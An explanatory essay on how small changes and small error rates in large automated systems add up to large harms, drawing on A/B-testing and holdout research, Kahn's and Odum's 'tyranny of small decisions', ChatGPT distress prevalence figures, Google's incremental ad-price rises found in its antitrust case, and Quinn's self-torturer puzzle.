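# Aggregate harm from incremental optimisation in large automated systems

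## How small changes and small error rates become large harms

Large automated systems make many everyday decisions, such as which posts a person sees, which card payments a bank stops and which insurance claims are approved without anyone reading them. The companies and agencies that run these systems usually improve them through many small changes rather than rebuilding them, and keep each change that raises a chosen metric. This is called *incremental optimisation*. The systems also make mistakes, at rates their operators know about and accept.

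A small harm or a small error rate can matter a lot across many cases. *Aggregate harm* is the total of many small, rare or separate harms, none of which looks serious alone. Economists and ecologists worried about it long before software firms existed. The worry is easy to overstate, though, since many small changes do no hidden damage.

### From a metric to a launch

A hypothetical travel insurer receives three million claims a year and pays most of them automatically. Its *goal*, G, is to pay valid claims quickly and refuse invalid ones. The insurer cannot measure G directly, because nobody knows for certain which claims were valid. It therefore tracks a *proxy metric*, M, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Here, M is the average number of hours between filing and decision.

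A fraud model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.8, the *decision threshold*, the system withholds payment until the claimant sends more documents. Withholding money from an honest claimant is a *false positive*, and paying a fraudulent one is a *false negative*. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would delay payment to fewer honest claimants but let through more fraud. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate honest and fraudulent claims perfectly.

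An engineer proposes removing an optional box on the claim form where people can explain anything unusual. The team runs an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives a change to a random group and compares that group with the rest. For two weeks, a random 5% of claims (about 5,800) come in on the shorter form, and the average time to a decision falls by 0.4%. The team has also set a *guardrail*, a limit on how much a second quantity may worsen while the main metric improves. Here, complaints may not rise by more than 1%, and they stay under that limit. The team releases the short form to every customer, a step called a *launch*, and moves on to the next idea.

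Suppose the box had mattered to one honest claimant in a thousand, such as a traveller whose ticket carried her maiden name and whose explanation used to bring her score below 0.8. Removing it would then mean withholding money from about six extra people in the test group, and from 3,000 over a year of full operation. Some would send the documents, some would wait for weeks, and some would give up. The guardrail doesn't count people who give up without complaining. The launch may still have been the right decision, since nearly three million other claimants would get their answer a little sooner, but the team never weighed that benefit against the harm because it had measured only speed.

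### Three routes to aggregate harm

The 3,000 travellers are an example of harm that adds up *across people*. If N is the number of cases, p the share that goes wrong and h the harm in each, the total harm is H = N × p × h, so even a very small p can give a large H when N is large. The formula also covers tiny harms that affect everyone. For example, a ten-second delay for 100 million users takes about 32 years of human time in total. Philosophers dispute whether seconds taken from many people can ever be as bad as years taken from one.

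What an operator sees as one failed login may be a serious harm to the person locked out. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes the case of Bill Baine, whose face the identification service ID.me failed to recognise after the US government adopted it for unemployment benefits. The fallback was a virtual appointment, but for weeks the screen showed the same wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes. Baine went months without benefits. Eventually a journalist guessed that his internet connection was at fault and suggested he try a public library in another town, where approval still took hours.

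The number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. The drop is alarming, but it is a poor estimate of p. Thomas and Bartolo themselves note that officials presumed some of the missing recipients were fraudsters, and that nobody knows how many had a genuine claim.

Harm can also build up *across steps*, through many launches to one system. Suppose each of 200 launches lowers some quality that nobody measures, such as the share of honest claimants who get paid without a struggle, by 0.1% of its current value. After all 200, about 82% of the starting level remains (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82), a total loss of about 18%.

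This arithmetic depends on the small effects all going in the same direction. If each launch were as likely to raise the unmeasured quality by 0.1% as to lower it by the same amount, 200 launches would typically leave it within a percent or two of where it began. Anyone who expects harm to accumulate therefore needs a reason to think the side effects will be mostly harmful. The usual reason is that a team that keeps only the changes that raise M will tend to keep those that raise it at the expense of whatever M leaves out. There is much less reason to expect accumulated harm when M and the unmeasured quality are unrelated or rise together.

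Finally, small error rates can cause large harms *across systems*, when many operators make the same error. If one insurer wrongly turns down a traveller, she can normally try another. But if all the insurers have bought the same fraud model, they will all turn her down, and each will see only its own small error rate.

Aggregate harm is harder to trace than a single large failure. When a dam breaks or a payment network goes down for a day, there is a date, a set of victims and usually a cause that an inquiry can find. Thomas and Bartolo argue that Western thinking about harm assumes cases like these, with one person, one action and one moment. They draw on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who compares algorithmic harm with pollution. Each release of waste from a refinery may do little, but the releases accumulate, and a neighbour who develops asthma cannot trace it to any one of them. According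 to Smuha, EU environmental law has ways of showing harm to society because many such cases would be hard to bring on the basis of individual rights.

Societal harm, as Thomas and Bartolo use the term, is broader than aggregate harm. It includes the loss of trust in public services and the self-censorship that widespread surveillance may produce, neither of which is simply the sum of separate injuries.

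Aggregate harm also differs from an ordinary externality. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary from Living Economics, defines what economists call an external cost as an uncompensated cost that falls on innocent third parties. The refinery's fumes are both an external cost and an aggregate harm. But one tanker that spills its cargo imposes a huge external cost in an afternoon without any accumulation, and accumulated harm can fall entirely on the people whose own choices produced it.

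### Kahn and the Ithaca railway

The classic account of that last possibility comes from Alfred E. Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. In 1966 he published an essay called "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" in the journal *Kyklos*, and his main example was the passenger railway that had served his own town. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way into Ithaca in every season and all weathers. When conditions were good people drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway had to live on what was left. It could not cover its costs and gave up the service, to the real dismay of the commuters who had been avoiding it. (Futility Closet dates the closure to May 1959. The Lehigh Valley Railroad did withdraw its best-known train that month, but it ran another until February 1961, so the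 town may have lost its last train somewhat later.)

Each traveller in this story is right to ignore the railway's survival when choosing how to travel, because on a clear morning the car is quicker and one ticket will not decide whether the railway survives. But the railway must make a single all-or-nothing decision that will last for many years, and it does so by adding up ticket sales. Those sales leave out the value to residents of knowing that the train will be there on the day of a snowstorm, because nobody sold that assurance separately and so nobody could pay for it. Kahn described each choice of the car over the train as also a vote for having no train later, cast by someone who assumed that the train would keep running.

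He expressed the general point as a formula. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with the large decision X, where X equals 100x, "it is not necessarily true" that the same consumers would have voted for X (quoted in Futility Closet).

Kahn also proposed asking each resident how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceed what people spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a failure of the market. In an invented example, 10,000 households each spend $20 a year on tickets but would each pledge up to $50, and the line costs $400,000 a year to run. Fares bring in only $200,000, so the railway closes, even though the households would have paid $500,000 to keep it open.

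The test is incomplete, because pledges of $30 would also exceed the fares, yet the resulting $300,000 would not have kept the trains running, and closing the line would then have been correct. The closure was a mistake by the residents' own standards only if their pledges would have exceeded the cost of the line as well as the fares. Kahn's evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent came from what he called an introspective experiment, in which he asked himself what he would pledge and did not have to pay it. The Ithaca story is convincing as an account of how sensible choices could add up to a result that nobody wanted, but it is less convincing as evidence that this happened in Ithaca.

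Small choices can also affect later ones. According to Living Economics, as railways lost passengers, they found it harder to attract capital and good managers, so the service got worse and driving became more reasonable. Even if the roads filled up, people would still prefer to drive as long as the trains got worse faster than the traffic did. By then, a traveller who picks the better mode of transport is choosing between options that earlier choices have already changed.

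In the same summary, a visitor from outer space comes to Earth 75 years ago and offers humanity a machine that carries people about at 60 to 80 miles an hour, in exchange for 40,000 lives a year, global warming, decaying inner cities and suburban sprawl. The summary's conclusion is that if there is a chance people would have refused, then arriving at the same place one purchase at a time is a product of the tyranny. This test is easy to meet, because there is some chance that people would refuse almost anything, and the offer leaves out benefits such as ambulances and cheaper freight. The example is more useful for showing that nobody ever put the bargain to a vote.

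Kahn did not conclude that governments should replace small market decisions with large ones of their own. He later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, and helped dismantle its controls. The Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917–2010* calls him the "father of airline deregulation" and credits him with fares that let ordinary families afford weekend flights. Millions of small decisions to buy a ticket produced that result too.

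In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum extended the idea from economics to environmental damage. He observed that almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Owners and officials had converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no one had planned the overall loss. The Florida Everglades suffered in the same way from each additional canal, road, retirement village and well for Miami. Odum wrote that "the central question is never addressed directly" at the higher levels of decision-making. He believed the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes, though like Kahn he offered no survey.

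A sequence of launches resembles Odum's marsh example more than Kahn's railway example, but a company that runs 200 launches has managers with authority over all of them. The travellers of Ithaca had nobody in that position who could have asked whether they wanted a train. Odum doubted that such authority was enough, because the agencies he had in mind got caught up in their own procedures and left the decisions to lower levels by default.

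### A worked example: distress among ChatGPT users

Multiplying a rate by a volume is easiest to follow with real numbers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap somewhat. OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare, which they are as a share of all conversations.

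The post doesn't give the total number of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the share by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* used the same share in August 2026 with 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million. The second figure is larger only because the user base had grown, so it isn't evidence that distress became more common. It also depends on the October 2025 share still being accurate ten months later.

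These are counts of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Suicidal thoughts exist in every population, so any service that reaches hundreds of millions of people will reach many who have them.

Even as a count of distress, the figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the result substantially, and that its detection must accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 100 are at risk, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,900. The resulting estimate is 150 people, or 0.15%, when the true rate is 0.10%, even though the detector wrongly flagged only about 6 in 10,000 of the users who were not at risk. OpenAI does not say whether it corrects its estimate for such errors.

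Estimating harm from the number of people in distress also requires knowing what share of them get a bad response and end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. No published figure gives that share. OpenAI reports that its updated model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, it gives only an estimated 65% fall in undesired responses, without the starting rate. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, which many engineers would be pleased with, about 1,200 people in distress would still get a poor response each week.

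Benefits multiply in the same way. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots can help some people who are struggling but also pose risks to vulnerable ones. NPR's report centres on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29, after months of confiding in ChatGPT what neither her parents nor her therapist knew. The size of the harm depends on questions such as whether different replies would have led her to tell someone, and prevalence figures do not measure this.

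OpenAI's first report on teenage users, released in October 2026, said that they average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Many teenagers could still be having long sessions, since a share just under 2% would be nearly 20,000 in every million. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that the teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, when the group's test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The group used a little over a dozen accounts, and OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. A test that small can reveal a fault, but it is far too small to establish how often the fault occurs, which is needed to estimate the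 total harm.

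## Why tests of single changes can miss their combined cost

The travel insurer in the earlier example tested its shorter claim form for two weeks on 5% of claims. Such a test can miss harm because it may end before people have fully reacted to the change, or include too few people to distinguish a slight loss from chance variation. Missing a slight loss from one change matters little, but large platforms test many changes, and the missed losses can add up.

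*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what experimenters from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about this problem. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. Most tests across the industry last two weeks or less, although travel sites often need longer because people book rarely. Many tested changes never launch, but a platform that tested 10,000 changes a year and launched 1 in 100 would still launch 100 a year.

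### Losses too small to detect

Suppose a platform shows a change to a million users and compares their average days of use per month, or some other quantity, with that of a million users who don't see it. Users differ widely, so the two averages would differ a little even if the change did nothing. The *standard error* is the typical size of that chance difference. For two groups of n users each, it equals σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual users vary. If σ is twice the mean, the standard error is 2 × √(2/1,000,000) times the mean, or about 0.28% of it.

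Companies usually treat a result as real, or *statistically significant*, if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A change with no effect produces such a result 5% of the time. For a change to produce one 80% of the time, its true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The chance of detecting a true effect of a given size is the test's *power*. With a standard error of 0.28%, the smallest effect that this test detects with 80% power is therefore 2.8 × 0.28%, or about 0.8%.

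A standard deviation of twice the mean is realistic. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports standard errors for listeners to the music service Pandora that imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 times the mean for days of listening and 2.9 times for hours. Analysts can remove some of the noise by adjusting for each user's past behaviour, so a good test may be somewhat more precise than the formula suggests.

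Suppose a change lowers the quantity by 0.1%, about a third of a standard error. The test would show a significant loss only about 5% of the time and a significant gain about 1% of the time. If the guardrail blocks only significant losses, about 95 of every 100 such changes will get through. Detecting a 0.1% loss with 80% power would take about 63 million users in each group, because halving the detectable effect requires four times as many users.

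A small average loss can also hide a larger loss for a few people. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Similarly, an average loss of 0.1% could be a 10% loss for one user in a hundred.

After fifty launches that each cause a 0.1% loss, 0.999^50 of the original level remains, or about 95.1%. No single test was likely to detect any of the 4.9% total loss. The platform could detect it with a *holdout*, a random group of users who don't receive certain changes for months or years. If a million users had missed all fifty launches, the gap between them and a million ordinary users would be about 17 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The holdout would reach 80% power after eight launches, when the combined loss is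 about 0.8%.

The 4.9% figure depends on the assumptions that each loss persists and that the losses multiply, as they did in the insurer's 200 launches. But real launches can interact. Two changes that annoy the same impatient users may cause a smaller combined loss than the formula gives, while two extra ads that people would tolerate separately may cause a larger one. The example also assumes that all fifty launches are harmful, which again needs justification.

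How each loss changes over time is just as uncertain. Sigerson and colleagues report that a test of notification badges at Pinterest first raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. If the fifty small losses faded in the same proportion, the total loss would be about 1.8%. If each one tripled, as the effect of extra ads did on Pandora, the total loss would be about 14%.

### Effects that take months to develop

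Companies know that short tests can mislead them, but they run them because a long test ties up users whom other experiments need and delays the next version of the product. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common distortions. Under the *novelty effect*, people respond strongly to a feature because it is new and then lose interest. Under the *primacy effect*, people need time to get used to a feature before they benefit from it, so the early result is too low. Huang and colleagues tried to correct for such changes with a statistical method that forecasts later effects from early data. In two long experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with over a million users, its forecasts had about 60% less bias than simpler ones, though a good deal of bias remained.

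Google found that people who keep seeing poor search ads learn to ignore them, which its researchers called *ads blindness*, and that people who see good ones become more willing to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why an ordinary test has trouble measuring these slow changes. Adding ads to a page changes the number of clicks immediately, and that direct effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. The change in users' habits is usually much smaller, so it is hard to separate from the direct effect.

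Google's first solution was to show one group of users the new ads for a long period, usually about three months, while another group saw the old ones, and then show both groups identical pages. Any difference in clicking at that point must come from habits that users formed earlier. But this method gave no result until the treatment had ended. To get results sooner, Google added a third group, which it picked afresh each day from users who normally saw the old ads, and showed it the new ads for that day only. These users saw the same kind of page that day as the long-treated group, so any difference in clicking between the two showed how far habits had already changed.

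Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and colleagues report that Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and that both users and the business benefited. They give no figures for those benefits, and they worked for Google. Still, an advertising company is unlikely to halve its ads because of evidence it doesn't believe. The researchers also said that short tests might have supported the view that more ads meant more money.

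Pandora's experiment, which ran from June 2014 to April 2016, gives the clearest numbers. Goli and colleagues analysed data from almost 35 million listeners. Pandora gave a tenth of its audience the usual advertising and put another 1%, about 1.8 million people, into each of nine groups. Each group had a different combination of advertising breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (one, one and a half or two). Because Pandora couldn't always fill a slot and changed the ads only in its mobile app, the heaviest schedule produced about 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest about 2.7.

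By the final month, people on the heaviest ad schedule were listening 2.9% less than the control group, and people on the lightest were listening 1.8% more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. Pandora had phased in the new schedules over six weeks, which makes the earliest readings less reliable but cannot explain growth that continued for many months afterwards.

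Here the two weaknesses of a short test would have made each other worse. At the sensitivity Goli and colleagues measured at the start, one more ad per hour would have cut listening by roughly 0.55%. With a million people in each group and Pandora's spread of listening hours, a test could reliably detect only losses of about 1.2% or more. A one-month test of that size would probably have found no loss, although the eventual loss of 2.1% was well above that threshold.

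The choice of metric also mattered. Only about 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest was split almost equally between people listening on fewer days and people stopping altogether, so a team that tracked only listening time per active day would have missed most of the decline. Some listeners responded to the extra ads by buying an ad-free subscription, which was good for the company. The experiment didn't measure how much worse off anyone felt.

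How long a test needs to run depends on the outcome being measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, but listening again took more than a year to settle.

### When the short-run result has the wrong sign

At Google and Pandora, the main danger was misjudging the size of an effect. An effect that reverses over time is worse, because a team that trusts the early result will launch something harmful or reject something useful.

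Facebook found such a case in its "minimum integrity holdout", a random group of users for whom the ranking system used fewer of the terms that lowered the position of low-quality posts. The terms that made the biggest difference were those against clickbait and "ads farms", low-quality sites filled with advertising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on leaked company documents and a later book, these users were more active by most measures after one month and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

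A team judging the filters by their first month would have had a reason to switch them off. The size of the later loss isn't public. Facebook's ranking also kept changing over those two years, so newer filters could have caused part of the gap between the groups.

In several other experiments that fit the pattern, low quality held people's attention at first but later led them to use the service less. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's by three months. When Facebook restricted notifications to the relevant ones, users at first spent less time on the site, but a year later they were spending more than the control group. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. They put more effort into refining their searches, which could easily have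 been mistaken for greater interest, and then gradually came back less often.

Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among experimenters at the 2026 workshop that reversals like these are rare, and that published work overstates them because they make better stories. A Microsoft team looked for cases where a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. Workshop participants expected reversals mainly from changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and pricing tests distorted by how far ahead customers book.

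The people who run these experiments are well placed to judge, and their view should count for more than a few famous anecdotes. But they also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Few platforms run many long tests, and those tests are not a representative sample, because teams stop obviously bad changes early and reserve long tests for the most important ones. A change that looks good at first and does harm later may also escape notice because, once it has launched to everyone, the company has no untreated group for comparison unless it has kept a holdout.

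Netflix provides some of the best evidence that short tests work. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 tests of its personalisation algorithms, which contained 1,098 separate versions. They used data from each member's first 14 days to predict that member's average over 63 days. In about 95% of cases, the forecast led to the same statistical conclusion as waiting for the full period.

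That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the versions had no significant effect on either reading. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of non-significant results would agree about 70% of the time by chance. Agreement was lower on the changes that mattered most. Of the versions that would have launched based on the two-week forecast, 79% also passed at two months, but these made up only 65% of all the versions that passed at two months. The forecast's errors were still fairly harmless, since none of the versions that would have launched had a significantly negative result at two months.

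Zhang and colleagues argue that the speed of shorter tests is worth the mistakes. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same gains, but shorter tests could in principle let it run four times as many. This is a serious argument, since users also lose out when slow testing delays a good change. However, the comparison stops at 63 days, when Pandora's effects were still far from their final size. It also provides little evidence about losses too small to be statistically significant on either date.

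Even if reversals never happened, the platform with fifty launches could still lose 4.9%, because each of its changes is slightly harmful both on the first day and a year later. Sigerson and colleagues say they do not cover ways of estimating the combined effect of many changes, with or without a holdout, so their reassurance applies to one launch at a time. It also concerns the platforms' own outcomes. The paper's standard example is the number of daily active users after six months, which can hold steady even if the product leaves those users worse off.

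### What holdouts have measured

A holdout measures the combined effect directly, and a platform can use one to study something other than its own traffic. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total by 2022, who see almost no ads. It assigns people to this group when they open an account, so they have missed nearly everything Facebook has done with advertising since they joined. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to estimate how much worse off the ads make the people who see them.

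Researchers surveyed 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries and asked whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum, ranging from $5 to $100 in the United States. Respondents knew that the offer might be real, and for 2% of them it was. The median user without ads valued a month of Facebook at $31.95, compared with $31.04 for the median user with ads, but the difference was not statistically significant.

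This is important evidence against the idea that years of advertising must have added up to a large hidden harm. The researchers conclude that people either don't mind the ads much or get enough useful offers from them to offset the annoyance. People with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook, which would suggest considerable harm if time were a measure of welfare. But some of that time may have gone to the advertisers' own sites.

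The result doesn't rule out a moderate loss of value. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a $3.06 decrease in the median value with ads to a $1.25 increase. By the same rule of 2.8 standard errors, the study had 80% power only for differences of at least $3.18, about 10% of the value. A survey of this size would probably have missed a fall of 4.9% (about $1.57), the total in the fifty-launch example.

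The survey also reached only people who were still using Facebook, so it left out anyone the ads had driven away. It compared normal advertising with almost none, so it does not show what more advertising would do. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and held a financial interest in it, and a fifth had worked there during the research. Those ties are a reason to repeat the study independently, although random assignment and real payments make the result hard to dismiss.

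A holdout has the greatest advantage over single tests in surveys of well-being. Suppose that each of fifty launches lowers users' average well-being by 0.002 standard deviations and that the losses add up. Detecting the loss from one launch with 80% power would take about 3.9 million survey answers in each group, which no company is likely to collect for a routine launch. Detecting the combined loss of 0.1 standard deviations with a holdout would take about 1,600 in each group.

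Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who had received a set of major ranking changes and a holdout group that had gone without them for six months. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average effect over those six months is unlikely. At Instagram, a 2020 comparison with a holdout group showed that recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying, but not how often people experienced it. The combined effect of many changes can evidently be good for users, and tests of single changes may miss that too.

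A holdout measures only the combined effect of the launches it withholds. If the group without fifty launches does better, the company knows that something went wrong but not which launches to reverse. Gains from several good launches may also mask the harm from a bad one. The total is also incomplete. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that randomises users cannot capture the effects on advertisers and publishers or their responses. If a ranking change rewards sensational headlines, publishers will write more of them, and users in the holdout will read them too. Both groups are then worse off, so the difference between them understates the damage.

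## When no single step seems to do harm

Google's research on ads blindness was about the people who see search ads, but in January 2018 its Ads Quality group discussed a similar problem for the businesses that buy them. Google's *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2018), an internal memo that later became a trial exhibit, describes prices on google.com as changing in small steps throughout the year. Most launches affected prices slightly as a side effect of another improvement, and some changed them deliberately. The author worried about how the changes "stack up over time" for individual advertisers, and asked how the company could assess their cumulative effect.

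Google had a model that predicted the long-run effect of small ad changes on users, but it had no such model for advertisers. The author admitted that "we can't really evaluate long term implications of small price changes". According to a comment on the memo, staff generally wanted a launch to bring in more revenue per search. The approval process therefore helped to push prices upwards, which is a reason to expect the small changes to add up rather than cancel out.

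The author mostly feared that advertisers would leave. If they responded to a price rise by lowering their bids, Google would notice and could adjust. But they might become dissatisfied with the product and move their budgets elsewhere months later, when nobody at Google could connect their departure to a particular launch. One colleague commented that the price at which an advertiser gives up might depend on how prices had reached that level.

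### How Google raised the price of a click

The memo became public because the US government and a group of states sued Google over its dominance in search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also found that the monopoly had let Google overcharge for the text ads on its results pages (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2024).

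Google sells these ads in an auction that takes place between a search and its results. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click, and pays only when somebody clicks. Google ranks the ads by a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − β

The predicted click rate is the estimated chance that a user will click on the ad, and β is an allowance for ads blindness. The ad with the highest score gets the top position, and its advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up.

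In an invented example, two hotels want to advertise on the same search. The Grand bids $10 a click and the Station bids $5. Both have a predicted click rate of 0.20, and β is zero, so their scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The Grand would still have won with any bid above $5, so it pays about $5.

Google could raise that price without anyone bidding more. One method, *squashing*, artificially increases the runner-up's predicted click rate. If Google treats the Station's rate as 0.22, the Station's score becomes 1.1, and the Grand pays 1.1 ÷ 0.20, or $5.50. A *reserve price*, the minimum at which Google will sell an ad, would have the same effect if Google set it at $5.50, and it works even when there is no runner-up. With *format pricing*, Google charges for extra links and lines of text that it used to add for free.

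In 2019, Google replaced format pricing with a system that occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads at random, so advertisers have to bid more to be sure of the top position. Mehta names this system, squashing and format pricing as Google's three main pricing tools. The 2018 memo predates the system and lists reserve prices in its place.

Google ran experiments to find out how much of each increase it could keep. In 2017, it charged 15% of advertisers sharply higher format prices for six weeks, and about half of the initial gain in revenue remained after they had reacted. Staff called this share "stickage". It was also roughly half in later tests of squashing and format pricing, including one that lasted six months. These tests only partly answered the memo's question, because they measured only how much of the extra revenue Google kept. Staff conceded in one internal document that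 the company had "no way to say what formats should cost".

Staff judged which price increases were safe by the changes advertisers were used to. About half of advertisers saw their cost per click change by 10% or more from one week to the next, so one document described a 10% rise as "safe", and a comment on another called 15% probably acceptable. Google planned to phase in one very large 2020 increase over 18 months. Mehta concluded that the company raised prices in steps so that advertisers would mistake them for the auction's ordinary fluctuations, or "noise". According to his later ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the steps were often between 5% and 15%. Advertisers could tell that prices were going up, but Google's research found that they mostly blamed themselves, their competitors or the season.

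As an illustration, not a finding of the court, ten rises of 5% compound to a total rise of 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The Grand's $5 click would then cost $8.14. If only half of each rise lasted, the total would be about 28% (1.025^10 ≈ 1.28) and the click would cost $6.40. An ordinary weekly swing of 10% is twice as large as any of these steps, but the swings go both ways and largely cancel out over a year, while the steps compound because they are all increases.

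The Grand would probably keep buying clicks at $8.14 each. If a click is worth the full $10 that it bid, the Grand still earns $1.86 per click, down from $5. No single price rise reduced those earnings by more than 39 cents per click.

### Google's defence and the court's order

Google's *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) argues that the price of a click is the wrong measure. If a click costs 20% more but is 50% more likely to lead to a sale, the advertising cost per sale falls by a fifth. Google maintained that its quality-adjusted prices had fallen this way, that it had matched its pricing changes with improvements worth more to advertisers, and that advertisers' own bids helped set what they paid. It said it did not announce every launch because each affected advertisers differently, which made a single notice impossible.

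The best evidence for this defence was that users clicked on about 10% of ads in 2011 and more than 30% in 2021. Mehta accepted that more clicks might well mean better results for advertisers. But the growth of online shopping and mobile search could also explain the increase, and the internal documents showed the company trying to find the most that advertisers would pay. He added that better ads would not have settled the matter. If an ad is worth $10 to a buyer, a monopolist can push its price towards $9, while in a competitive market a rival could offer the same ad for $7.

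Google's argument is relevant to the size of the harm. If the ads improved enough, advertisers could have paid 63% more per click and still been better off than before, though worse off than with real competition. The documents are clearer about intent. Google's engineers knew that squashing and format pricing raised prices, and wanted them to, so the individual steps looked insignificant only to the advertisers.

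As part of the remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. The plaintiffs had asked for a monthly report on every change, but Judge Mehta thought this too burdensome because it could require thousands of disclosures a year. He told the plaintiffs and a technical committee to decide which changes Google must report, aiming for those that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage.

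A limit of this kind can miss the pattern that the court described. If the committee set it at 5%, Google could raise prices by 4% ten times, a total of 48%, without reporting anything. The committee could prevent this by also counting together all the changes made within a year.

Google has appealed against the whole ruling. It argues that Apple and others chose its search engine on merit (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The remedies took effect in February 2026, but *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Mehta complained in October about delays in getting them ready. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeal court will hear the case in January 2027. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, so Mehta's findings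 on Google's pricing could stand even if the court overturns his ruling on its contracts.

### Quinn's self-torturer

Anyone who compared the advertisers' accounts from one year to the next could have seen the losses. Philosophers have constructed harder cases, in which nobody can notice a difference between one step and the next, yet the combined result is terrible.

The best-known case about a single person comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 paper "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer". A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can compare settings by trying them, but then each week he must stay where he is or move up by one, and he can never move down. Each move up earns him $10,000. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agony, and at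 the top he would gladly give back his $10 million to return to 0.

The reasoning that takes him there rests on three premises:

1. He feels no difference between any setting and the next one up.
2. If two settings feel the same, he is better off at the higher one with an extra $10,000.
3. Each week he should choose whichever of his two options is better.

Together they give him a reason to move up every week until he reaches 1,000. His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such *intransitive* preferences, because whatever somebody with them chooses, there is another option he would prefer.

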